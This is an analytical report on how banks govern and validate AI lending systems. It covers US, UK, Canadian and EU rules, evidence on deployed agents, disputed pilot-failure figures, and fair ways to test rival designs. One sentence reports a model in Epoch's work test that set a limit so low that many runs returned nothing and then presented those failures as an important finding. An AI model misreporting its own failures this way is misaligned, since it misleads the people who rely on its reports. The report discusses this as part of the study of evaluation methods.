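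The framework rates a system mainly by what could go wrong, how much authority the system has and how closely people oversee it, with less weight on technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafting. At the example bank, Team B's system would warrant tighter control if it approved loans by itself than if a loan officer made each decision. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that explainability and reversibility also matter.

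This could restore some of the advantage that Team A loses under SR 26-2, since an examiner who asks how a system reached a recommendation will learn more from a log than from a memo. But the framework is even less strict than the guidance. Banks aren't expected to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), and it sets no enforceable standards. Morrison Foerster adds that a bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its model risk work to each use of AI.

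A state-chartered bank would face different examiners. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use when inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, have also been questioning banks about advanced models. One question is whether a bank can control increasingly autonomous systems. Much of the regulators' concern is about cyberattacks and financial stability, so their questions may not help a validator who wants to know why a bakery got a loan.

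### The request for information

When the agencies replaced SR 11-7, they said they would soon ask the public about model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Such a request lets agencies gather opinions before deciding whether to act, and imposes no new rules (The Daily Record, 2026). The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026. They made a similar request in March 2021, before ChatGPT existed (ABA Banking Journal, *Agencies Seek Information on Banks’ Use of AI, Machine Learning*, 2021).

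Some of the responses will probably resemble the Consumer Bankers Association's October 2025 comment to the White House science office (CBA, 2025). The association asked for an "innovation-centric" approach to model risk and vendors, and wanted the agencies to relieve what it called ungrounded concerns about AI by training their staff.

State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal exclusion, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. Harker (2026) is less drastic, arguing in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of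 the tools they need.

### The UK, Canada and the European Union

*Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, describes international approaches to model and AI risk as increasingly divergent. The two loan systems show how much these approaches differ.

| Rules | Start date | Team A's scorecard | Team B's generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, SR 26-2 | April 2026 | Covered | Excluded |
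| UK, SS1/23 | May 2024 | Covered | Probably covered |
| Canada, E-23 | May 2027 | Covered | Covered |
| EU AI Act | December 2027 | Uncertain | Covered if the borrower is a person |

The UK's SS1/23 sets out expectations from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The PRA expects these banks to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk. SS1/23's definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, so a written recommendation could count. The PRA also expects banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based methods that affect important decisions. The US guidance leaves out both qualitative outputs and these rule-based methods.

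Canada's banking supervisor published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025. It will apply to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, and its definition of a model explicitly includes AI and machine learning. Banks are supposed to review riskier models in more depth, much as in the US.

The EU's AI Act, which carries penalties, classes AI systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the design, build in automatic logging and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, as the National Law Review explains in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

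The Act would not cover a loan to the bakery if the bakery is a company, but it might if the owner borrows in their own name. The Act also almost reverses the American position on which systems are covered. Team B's model is clearly an AI system, while the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on that term leave some doubt about a plain logistic regression. The Act doesn't require Team A's design, though. Team B could keep automatic logs and put a loan officer in charge of every decision without adding any checkable steps.

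### Does validation improve models or delay them?

Bankers have complained for years that validation is slow, and the complaint has some support. The American Banker article says that applying SR 11-7 rigidly to language models created uncertainty that was slowing thoughtful deployment. It supports removing the framework for that reason, but objects to removing it without a replacement. This is an informed opinion, but the article does not measure how long the delays lasted or what the banks lost.

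The best large-scale evidence on the other side is the European Central Bank's Targeted Review of Internal Models, which included 200 investigations at 65 large banks between 2016 and 2021. The banks had already validated the models, which helped set how much capital each bank needed, but the inspectors still found more than 5,000 deficiencies. The review raised the banks' risk-weighted assets, the total used to set their capital requirements, by about €275 billion, or 12% of the amount the models covered.

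The result suggests that careful outsiders find problems that a bank's own validators miss or tolerate, which casts some doubt on internal validation. The result doesn't show that the corrected models predict losses better, because many of the deficiencies were departures from regulations, and a more cautious model isn't necessarily more accurate.

A bank could measure the benefit of validation by keeping the version of each model that developers first submitted and running it alongside the approved version, without using its predictions in lending decisions. If the approved scorecards predict defaults on later loans better than the original ones, the validators have improved them. Published comparisons of this kind are hard to find, perhaps because banks have little reason to publicize the flaws in their first drafts.

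Without them, the argument depends on how much a delay costs and how often a review prevents a serious mistake. Suppose the bank makes 2,000 small-business loans a year and loses $75,000 on each default. A sound new scorecard would cut defaults from 5% to 4%, saving $1.5 million a year, so a six-month review of it costs $750,000 in lost savings. A scorecard with a hidden flaw would raise defaults to 6% for two years before anyone noticed, at a cost of $3 million. Even if the review always catches such a flaw, it is worth the delay only if at least 20% of new scorecards have one, because at 20% the average loss avoided and the average saving given up are both $600,000.

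A one-month review of a sound scorecard would cost only $125,000, so the review would be worthwhile if just 4% of scorecards had such a flaw. Both sides could reasonably accept that calculation, since it supports validation but gives a strong reason to make it faster. It also gives Team A's sponsor a better argument to bring to a funding committee than an appeal to good governance. If Team A's scorecard is sound, and its logs and separate steps let validators finish in one month instead of six, those features are worth $625,000 to the bank.

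## Which designs move from pilot to production

After a validator approves a system for use, the bank still has to connect it to the loan software, train the loan officers and pay the running costs, and projects can fail at this stage too. The most detailed study of the systems that companies run suggests that auditable designs are not scarce among them, which is evidence against the idea that such designs usually lose inside organizations. However, the study covers structure and human control, which are not quite the same as auditability.

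### What deployed agents look like

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, researchers interviewed the teams behind 20 AI agents and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main survey results cover the 86 systems that had reached a pilot or production.

In 16 of the 20 cases, a structured workflow largely determined what the agent did next. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity, and then identifies risks. Its designers fixed this order, but it works on its own within each step. Some other pipelines had more than 20 subtasks. Only one of the 20 agents could explore freely, and its team kept it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't affect live systems.

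| Feature | Share | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a structured workflow | 80% | 20 cases |
| Has no formal benchmark (test tasks with known answers) | 75% | 20 cases |
| Runs at most 10 steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| Runs fewer than 5 steps before a person intervenes | 47% | 60 survey answers |
| People evaluate its output | 74% | 31 survey answers |
| Another language model evaluates its output | 52% | 31 survey answers |
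| Fixed rules evaluate its output | 42% | 31 survey answers |

Team A's system runs five steps and Team B's answers a single prompt, so both of the bank's designs would fall within the 10-step limit, and step count is no reason to prefer either. An agent that decides for itself how to work through the loan file over dozens of steps seems to be rare.

The workflow count is more relevant to Team A, although a structured workflow may not be logged. A person who approves every finished answer may never look at the steps behind it.

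### Why teams gave up capability for control

The teams mostly wanted agents that behave correctly every time. In the survey, 38% of respondents ranked core technical performance, which includes reliability, as their biggest challenge, far more than chose any other category.

Limiting the number of steps an agent can take is a crude but effective way to make it more reliable. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of making a mistake on each step. It will complete a 10-step run without mistakes 82% of the time, but a 100-step run only 13% of the time. A person looking for the cause of a problem also has much less to search through after 10 steps than after 100.

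Slow feedback is another reason for caution. The team behind the insurance agent learns about some errors only when they cause financial losses or delay a patient's approval. Seven of the 20 teams relied on expert reviewers while they built test sets from scratch. Teams that used a language model as a judge sent its low-confidence cases to experts, and some also had people check a random sample of the confident ones.

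Many teams limited the damage an agent could do. Six gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents investigates software failures, writes bug reports and proposes a plan for engineers to carry out. Companies also tended to deploy agents to their own employees first, since colleagues can catch errors before customers see them.

This checking takes time, but most teams could accept the delay. In the survey, 66% of deployed systems could take minutes or longer to respond, and interviewees said that even a five-minute response was more than ten times faster than giving the task to a colleague. Team A probably loses little if its pipeline is slower than Team B's single prompt.

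Switching to a better model doesn't always help, because a team tunes its prompts and tests to one model's behavior. Some teams had to keep an old model running alongside a new one because the upgrade broke their workflow.

These teams chose structure for reliability, and auditability was mostly a side effect. If a later model is reliable without fixed steps, many teams will have little reason to keep them. Reaching production also doesn't prove a system is better than what it replaced, since only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with existing software or human work.

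### Why almost nobody ranked governance first

Only one of 29 respondents (3%) ranked transparency and governance as their top challenge. This is weak evidence against Team A, because even in a random sample, one such answer would be compatible with a true share of about 15%.

The survey also split an auditor's concerns among several categories. It put explainability and accountability under transparency and governance, but version tracking for auditability under data and model integrity. It put testing and validation under system integration, and regulation under compliance and user trust, which 17% ranked first.

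Most respondents who gave their role were engineers or had other technical jobs, and a bank's validators would probably rank the categories differently. The restrictions may also have made governance less pressing, because an agent that can only suggest a bug fix raises few questions about who is responsible for its actions.

Finally, the main results leave out systems that governance problems stopped before a pilot, so they would include few governance problems even if such problems were common.

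### What the sample leaves out

The researchers recruited through their own professional networks and events for people who build agents, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Six of the 20 cases were still pilots. The bigger problem is that nobody knows how many structured and unstructured prototypes the companies started with. The count of 16 to 4 gives the relative survival rate only after dividing by that starting mix:

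*relative survival of structured designs = (16 ÷ 4) ÷ (structured prototypes ÷ other prototypes)*

If companies had started equal numbers of structured and other prototypes, the structured designs would have been four times as likely to survive as the others. If 80% of the prototypes had been structured, both kinds would have been equally likely to survive. If 90% had been, structured designs would have been less than half as likely to survive.

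Some evidence about the starting mix of designs comes from a survey in which agents ran more steps without a person across all systems than across deployed systems alone. The full survey includes deployed systems as well as prototypes and research systems, so the gap between the deployed systems and the prototypes alone must be larger than the published comparison suggests.

Two explanations fit this gap. Teams may scale back an ambitious prototype before deploying it, or ambitious prototypes may fail while modest ones survive. The researchers favor the first, but the survey did not follow individual prototypes over time, so it can't distinguish between them.

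### Autonomy in 2026

The study's data end in November 2025, and models have improved considerably since. If the agent in the earlier example made mistakes on 0.2% of its steps instead of 2%, it could run 100 steps as reliably as it once ran 10. A limit that made sense in 2025 might now only slow the agent down.

Companies are using more agents. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people conducted in May and June. Among respondents at organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said they were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller organizations stayed at 22%. These figures don't show how much autonomy companies allow them, because an agent that thousands of employees use can still stop for approval after every step.

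In the Bank of England's 2026 survey, only 2% of the financial firms that answered in full had agents that could act with little human involvement. British finance is cautious, so the share is probably higher elsewhere.

Autonomy is most likely to grow in software development, because programmers can often test finished code without following how an agent wrote it. The one unconstrained agent in *Measuring Agents in Production* moves old code to a newer version of Spark, a data-processing system. It makes and tests its changes in a copy of the real environment, and the code goes into use only after passing automated checks.

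In the McKinsey survey, 31% of respondents at the larger organizations said they were scaling coding agents, whose output can be tested. But testable output can't be the only thing that matters, because no automated test can establish whether a summary of company policy is good, and agents are being scaled in knowledge management too. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives McKinsey's breakdown by function, in which 11% of all respondents were scaling agents in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering.

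Tests also catch only the errors that someone thought to test for. The bank has no quick test for a loan recommendation. The nearest equivalent is Team A's check of each extracted figure against the page, which covers only one part of the job. So Team B can't yet use the best argument for autonomous coding agents.

### Where the 95% failure rate comes from

Most discussion of failed pilots relies on a simpler figure from MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025), which reported that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI. NANDA is a project at the MIT Media Lab that develops protocols for AI agents.

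The report uses 95% for several different things. It is the share of organizations with zero return in one place, the share of pilots with no measurable effect on profit and loss in another, and the failure rate of custom and task-specific AI tools in a third. The report breaks down the last figure: 60% of organizations had evaluated such tools, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had reached production.

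If these are all shares of the same organizations, a quarter of those that began a pilot reached production. The failure rate for pilots would then be 75%, which is still high but well below 95%, because much of the 95% never ran a pilot. The breakdown also excludes general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, about 83% of which went from pilot to implementation.

The sample was small. According to PPC Land's *MIT reveals 95% of GenAI initiatives fail as learning gap widens*, the researchers interviewed people from 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and examined more than 300 publicly disclosed projects. If the 5% refers to the 52 organizations, it means two or three of them. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, instead reports 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, and other pages have repeated those numbers.

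A task-specific tool counted as a success if users or executives said it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. A tool that saved every employee ten minutes a day could fail that test if nobody mentioned it. The researchers call their deployment figures "directionally accurate" and say they come from individual interviews, not official company reporting.

The observation period may also have been too short. DX's *The AI Divide* says it covered about six months after the first pilots, yet the NANDA report says companies with more than $100 million in revenue took nine months or longer to go from pilot to full implementation. A successful project at a large company could easily have counted as a failure.

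Kahn points out that NANDA has an interest in the result, because companies unhappy with today's tools might want the kind of agents its protocols support. He found no sign that this had skewed the survey. But the report names NANDA's framework as part of the solution, so there is more reason to doubt its explanation of the failures than its count of them.

The report says most tools fail because they don't remember feedback or fit into existing work. It lists opaque decision support among the tools that often struggled, which would count against the bank's Team B. But it also describes a lawyer whose firm spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool. She found the tool's summaries rigid and kept using ChatGPT for drafts because she could steer it. Loan officers might abandon Team A's pipeline for the same reason, however good its log is.

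### Other popular figures

Deloitte found that 25% of leaders had moved at least 40% of their AI experiments into production. This is a share of leaders, so it doesn't show what share of experiments failed. If ten companies each run ten pilots and deploy three, 30% of the pilots reach production, but no company reaches the 40% mark. The figures are the leaders' own estimates from August and September 2025, and every company in the survey already had at least one AI system in daily use. Deloitte also found that 54% expected to reach 40% within three to six months, but this is only a forecast.

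Deloitte's explanation for stalled pilots is more useful. A small team can run a pilot in a few months on cleaned-up data, separate from the company's other systems. Production adds security reviews, compliance checks, unusual cases and maintenance, so a project planned for three months can take 18. Leaders then find it easier to fund another cheap pilot than to finish the last one. Either of the bank's teams could face these problems, though Team A should have less to add because of its checks.

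ISG's *State of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) is more optimistic. It found that 31% of the use cases it studied had reached full production, twice the share in its 2024 study.

| Source | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| MIT NANDA | 5% | Organizations with a custom or task-specific tool in production |
| Deloitte | 25% | Leaders who estimate that at least 40% of their experiments are in production |
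| ISG | 31% | Prioritized use cases in full production |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 44% | Respondents whose organizations are scaling AI across the enterprise |

These figures measure different things, so they don't contradict one another. The failure rate depends just as much on how success is defined. In the McKinsey survey, 37% of respondents credited AI with at least some of their organization's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. Only about 6% credited it with 5% or more of that profit and also called its value significant. Counting all other respondents as failures gives a rate of 63% by the first definition and about 94% by the second.

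Another common claim is that 88% of AI pilots fail. The figure matches research by the firm IDC and the computer maker Lenovo, in which only four of every 33 proofs of concept reached production. *Deloitte CEO Reveals <30% of Enterprise AI Pilots Scale Successfully*, an anonymous web page, credits the figure to IDC. Kahn credits it to a 2023 finding by the consulting firm Capgemini but doesn't name a study.

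None of these surveys reports results separately for end-to-end prototypes and auditable systems, so even a perfect count of failed pilots would do little to test the hypothesis. If three-quarters of all pilots fail, many of both kinds must fail after winning funding.

### Bought and built systems

According to the NANDA report, AI tools developed with an outside partner reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for tools built internally. By those figures, internal builds succeeded about half as often, though Kahn writes that they succeeded "only one-third as often".

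The comparison is weak. If these were success rates for the same tools as the 5% figure, the overall rate would be between 33% and 67%, not 5%. The report also says it lacks precise data on how many projects of each kind companies started, which is needed to calculate success rates. One of its tables labels the figures "% of Deployments", and they add up to about 100%, so they may only show what shares of the successful tools were bought and built. In that case buying would look even better, because the researchers saw far more attempts to build. But they warn that companies that buy may differ in other ways, such as having more skilled purchasing staff.

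If buying works better, companies may end up with less auditable systems without preferring them. In the Bank of England's survey, far more firms had deep knowledge of their own systems than of third-party systems. A vendor's product may still be decomposed into steps. Fifteen of the 20 agents in *Measuring Agents in Production* served outside business customers, and most of the 20 followed structured workflows. But customers can check the steps only if the vendor exposes them, so they should ask for that before signing a contract.

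AI may also be making it easier to build software in-house. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organization had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because coding agents could build it in-house. The survey doesn't report how many of these replacements reached production. A bank that builds its own software can at least read the code, though coding agents can write a lot of code that no employee has read.

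### The Netflix Prize

Even a contest with a clear measure of success can produce a winner that nobody deploys. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. Netflix measured accuracy by root mean squared error, which is the typical error in stars, with large mistakes weighted more heavily.

After a year, the leading team in Netflix's contest had achieved an 8.43% improvement by combining 107 algorithms, which took more than 2,000 hours of work. According to Amatriain's *Big & Personal*, a 2013 account from inside Netflix, the company looked at the two best algorithms. They had errors of 0.8914 and 0.8990 on their own, and blending them reduced the error to 0.88. Netflix's engineers still had to adapt them from the contest's 100 million ratings to the company's more than 5 billion, and make them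 respond when customers added new ratings. Both algorithms went into production and were still in use in 2013.

The entry that won the $1 million two years later blended hundreds of models. Netflix tested some of the entry's new methods but decided the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work. Its business had also shifted toward streaming, so it could see what people watched, searched for and browsed. Predicting star ratings had become only one part of choosing what to show them.

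Netflix got two useful algorithms from the contest, though the example is sometimes told as a story about wasted prize money. It shows that a company can take the best parts of an impressive entry and leave the rest. If Team B's model turns out to be excellent at finding risks in the owner's description, the bank could add that one step to Team A's pipeline. The example doesn't show that auditable systems win in the end, because Netflix's objections were about cost and usefulness, and the two algorithms it kept were not especially easy to follow either.

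### Losing after the demonstration

The evidence from deployed systems is mainly about the two later ways of losing, which are failing the pilot and passing it without reaching production. It shows little about which projects get funded. *Measuring Agents in Production* combines pilots with production systems, so it can't separate the two failures, but it makes it hard to believe that structured designs rarely reach production. The Netflix Prize and Deloitte's account of stalled pilots both involve projects that worked in a trial but then cost too much to finish.

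There are only hints about how funding is decided. When NANDA asked executives to divide an imaginary $100 among uses of AI, they gave most of it to sales and marketing (about 50% in one part of the report and 70% in another), at least partly because results are easier to measure there. This fits the idea that visible results attract money, but it compares departments, not designs. One chief information officer told NANDA that only one or two of the dozens of demonstrations they had seen that year were useful, so demonstrations evidently don't impress some executives easily.

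The bank could also fund Team B and end up with something close to Team A's design. If the validators insist that every figure link to a page, and the loan officers want the ratios calculated separately, Team B's engineers would add an extraction step, a checking step and ordinary code for the ratios. The project would then correctly count as a win for the prototype in a tally of funded projects, and as a structured workflow in a survey of deployed systems a year later.

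Some prototypes reach production without anyone deciding that they should. In interviews, Deloitte found that leaders at some organizations were discovering AI models in use that had never gone through formal oversight. One leader learned that the company had no clear list of the AI tools it was running.

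## Testing rival designs on equal terms

Under the process described so far, the example bank learns which design suits it better only after paying for one of them. To choose well at the start, it needs to know how often each system is still wrong after people have reviewed its work, what that review costs, and what an average error costs.

### What each design would cost the bank

Suppose the bank handles 10,000 loan files a year. After review, Team A's system gets 97.0% of them right and Team B's gets 93%, as in the earlier five-step arithmetic. Using the unrounded accuracy rates, that leaves about 296 errors a year for Team A and 700 for Team B. Checking Team A's steps costs $40 more per file than checking Team B's memo, or $400,000 more a year.

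| Average cost of an error | Team A, errors plus extra review | Team B, errors | Cheaper design |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $548,000 | $350,000 | Team B |
| $990 | $693,000 | $693,000 | Neither |
| $2,000 | $992,000 | $1,400,000 | Team A |

The break-even point is the extra review cost divided by the number of errors it prevents:

*$400,000 ÷ (700 − 296) ≈ $990 per error*

This figure is sensitive to the assumptions. The $40 per file covers half an hour of a loan officer's time at $80 an hour. If the extra checking took ten minutes, it would cost about $13 per file, and Team A would be cheaper whenever an average error cost more than $330. But if better language models made half as many errors, Team A's lead would shrink to about 112 errors a year, and the break-even at $40 per file would rise to about $3,600.

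The cost of an error is harder to estimate because a few errors cause nearly all the losses. An error that leads to a default can cost $75,000, while many others are harmless. If one error in 50 leads to such a default and the rest are harmless, the average error costs $1,500 and the bank should choose Team A. If only one in 100 does, the average is $750 and the bank should choose Team B.

Executives can't learn either cost from a demonstration. A bad loan takes a year or more to default, and nobody in the room is doing the checking that loan officers would have to do on every ordinary file.

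### Files the builders have never seen

The easiest way to improve on a demonstration is to let someone other than the builders choose the files. Some fairly direct evidence comes from biology. In *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) looked at software that cleans up data from a chip used to measure chemical marks on DNA. In the papers that introduced them, new methods beat older rivals in 18 of 19 comparisons. When researchers who had developed neither method compared the same pairs, the newer one won about 64% of the time.

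The new methods were better on average, but much less reliably than their developers' own tests suggested. Buchka and colleagues counted wins without measuring their size, and the person recording the results knew which papers were neutral. The gap could have arisen without cheating, because a developer whose own method does badly will look for a bug but may accept a rival's bad result without checking.

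*Toward better benchmarking* describes the standard defense in scientific contests, where organizers give entrants one set of data to build with and another for feedback, and withhold a third for the final score. At the bank, the model risk staff could draw past files at random, have experienced underwriters establish the right answers, and run both systems on the files once. To measure accuracy after review, they would also need loan officers to check the output, with different officers for each system so that nobody remembers a file from checking the other system's output.

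By the usual statistical standards, detecting the difference between 97% and 93% takes about 460 files, if both systems process the same files and their errors are unrelated. If two underwriters each spend an hour on every file at $80 an hour, their answers cost about $74,000, which is much more than a demonstration costs but very little compared with a $2 million build.

A team can still game such a test by taking it many times. Suppose Team B tries ten prompts on 100 files, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 90%. If their errors are unrelated, the best of the ten will score almost 95% on average. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes this problem at Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks language models by users' votes. The site let a few companies test several models privately and submit only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the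 best score by about 100 points.

Variants of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit of retrying. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related variants, the number Meta reportedly tested before one release, need the same correction as between 5 and 19 unrelated ones. They also checked 394 pairs of adjacent models on another public ranking. In 391 pairs, the gap was too small to support the claim that the higher model was better, even before correcting for retries. The bank should therefore allow one scored run per team, retire the files afterward, and be ready to call the result a tie.

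The people who score the output can be biased too, so they shouldn't know which system produced it. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* covers 142 studies, of which only 29% reported blinded evaluation and 56% gave no information about it. At the bank, a table with page numbers would identify Team A's system, so someone would first have to put both systems' figures and recommendations into the same format. That removes the memo's polish from the comparison, but it also removes the page links, so the bank has to separately measure accuracy after review.

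Having another language model score the files would save the underwriters time but could produce very unreliable scores. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, describe a set of automated judges that Meta had used for more than a year to evaluate agents that talk to businesses' customers. When independent auditors first checked how well the judges detected failures by the agent itself, the judges scored −0.022 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

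After repeated audits and corrections, the score rose to 0.55. The automated judges ended up better than the human reviewers at detecting a different problem, missing business information. The experts also had to correct some of their own reference labels in the process. An automated judge can therefore be useful, but the bank's underwriters would need to check a random sample of the judge's verdicts, and sometimes each other's.

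A vendor's benchmark scores can't replace this testing. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own routine work and grades them by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the leading models met 65% of the requirements. One model set a limit so low that 22% of the runs in its experiment returned no answer, then reported the failures as an important finding about AI. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the employee standard.

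### Running the systems silently

Past files can't reveal a problem that begins after the bank collected them. In a silent run, a system processes new cases as they arrive without showing its output to the people doing the work.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) shows how much running a model silently can expose. The team built a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which ones have a blockage that will need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on images held out from the original data. Between August and December 2020, they ran it silently on 523 kidneys of new patients. It classed every kidney as blocked, and its AUC fell to 0.50.

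The new patients were younger and more of them had blockages on the right side, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main problem was that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.85, and a retrained version scored 0.91 in a second silent trial. Nobody could have found this problem by holding out more of the original images, because those were all JPEGs. A new scanner in one of the bank's branches could cause a similar problem for either team.

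Silent running can also compare a model with the process already in use. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that listed 100 people at risk of homelessness in September 2022. Over the next year, 22 of them used homelessness services, and the existing process would have missed 17 people who would have received proactive help under the model. The run couldn't show whether help would have kept those people housed, so the researchers planned a randomized trial of rental assistance.

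Silent trials are popular in medicine partly because they are safe. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that running silently let UK hospital governance teams approve a test of chest X-ray software as a routine service evaluation. But people often run these trials badly. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 of them, most of which reported technical measures such as AUC. Far fewer checked the model's output against what was wrong with the patients. There are no formal guidelines for silent trials.

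The example bank receives more than 800 files a month, so a one-month silent run of both systems would be large enough to compare their accuracy. Connecting both to the bank's loan software would take real work, and the bank would also have to pay reviewers to check output that nobody uses. Teams could game the run by adjusting their systems halfway through or leaving out files that failed to load. The bank can prevent this by freezing both versions and counting every failed file as an error.

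A silent run still won't show whether loan officers trust the output too much or ignore it, so the bank has to let them use it to find out.

### Putting a challenger beside the system in use

In a live comparison, the bank assigns some cases at random to a new system and leaves the rest with the current process. Random assignment stops a sponsor from sending the easy cases to the system they prefer. Running both in the same weeks also keeps a change in the economy from making either one look better than it is.

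The digital bank Nubank does this with customer-support agents. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* that a new version must pass offline tests before it serves live customers. In a live test on card-delivery questions, the new agent's satisfaction score was 37 percentage points higher than that of earlier versions, and the share of requests it resolved without passing the customer to a person was 29 points higher. Nubank's agents choose many of their own steps, but the company logs every tool they use and adds mandatory compliance checks. The test only compared versions of the agent, so it doesn't show whether fixed steps would have done better.

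Gupta and colleagues point out that an easy way to raise satisfaction is to pass the hardest cases and the angriest customers to people. Counting those handoffs helps, but penalizing all of them would be a mistake. *CARE* (2026), which also describes live tests of customer-service agents, treats an appropriate handoff as a correct outcome. Team A's system should get credit for referring the bakery's blurred tax return to a loan officer, but not for referring every file.

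Live tests put customers at risk. Nubank therefore tries candidate versions on simulated customers first, according to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026). The simulated and live scores were closely correlated, but the comparison covered only four deployed versions.

Live tests are also slow, and companies can run only a limited number. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, describe tests at Meta that each take seven days. They asked whether a score computed offline could predict how changes to an AI assistant would affect users' engagement. The raw score from a trained classifier predicted the wrong direction in 31 of 113 comparisons. After they calibrated it against earlier live results, it predicted the right direction in all of them. They computed the predictions before each experiment but decided how to analyze them afterward, and the predictions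 agreed less well with live results when the competing models were of similar ability.

The lesson about easily measured scores also applies to lending, although engagement is a poor measure of a good loan decision. A bank that can't wait years for defaults might instead compare models by late payments in the first six months. It should first check on old loans whether those late payments would have ranked its past models correctly.

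Even in a short live test, the bank could time how long loan officers take to review randomly assigned files. If checking Team A's steps takes ten minutes rather than the estimated half hour, the bank would find out within weeks.

### Paying in stages and asking reviewers early

None of these tests helps much if the bank has already committed the full budget. It could instead release the money in stages. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026) proposes a sequence for software that assigns tasks to AI agents: replay old cases, run silently, allow only low-risk live tasks, then run a randomized comparison where possible. The organization sets the pass marks before testing begins. *Phorecaster365* (2026) proposes a system for forecasting drug sales with a similar sequence, in which "an attractive forecast plot" isn't enough to reach the next stage. Neither paper tests whether organizations that fund projects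 this way choose better systems.

A first stage can pay for itself even if it stops few projects. If it costs $200,000 and the rest of the build costs $2 million, it needs to stop a doomed build at least one time in ten. This calculation ignores the delay and the risk of stopping a good project by mistake.

Paying the teams in stages can also hurt Team A. If the first payment depends on a quick, visible result, Team B can write a prompt in a week while Team A is still building its checks. The first stage should therefore test accuracy on unseen files, and Team A may need more time or money to reach it. A sponsor can also defeat the arrangement by persuading the committee to relax a pass mark after a team misses it, though writing the marks down in advance at least makes this embarrassing.

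The bank's validators can help set them. The evidence that early review helps is thin and comes mostly from the interviews with ethics staff at technology companies. But if a validator spends two days on each of the two designs at $1,000 a day, the review costs $4,000, which is worth paying if it prevents a $2 million write-off in one contest out of 500.

Early involvement threatens the validators' independence. Someone who helped shape Team A's scorecard may be reluctant to reject it a year later, so a different person should make the final decision. Early reviewers may also favor whatever they already know how to review. The bank could reduce that bias by asking them what evidence they would need to approve each system, rather than which one they prefer. The sponsor then couldn't claim later not to have known what was required, though a team might meet only those requirements and neglect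 everything else. A team could also change its design after the early review, so the bank should record what the validators saw.

### A trial of outcomes instead of an inspection

If the bank can measure results this well, it may not need to inspect the design. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that patients do better on them. Likewise, if borrowers and the bank do better with Team B's system in a fair trial, it may not matter that nobody can follow its reasoning.

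One of the largest trials of this kind tested AI in breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, according to Lund University, software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and scored each mammogram's risk, which determined whether one or two of them read it.

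| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

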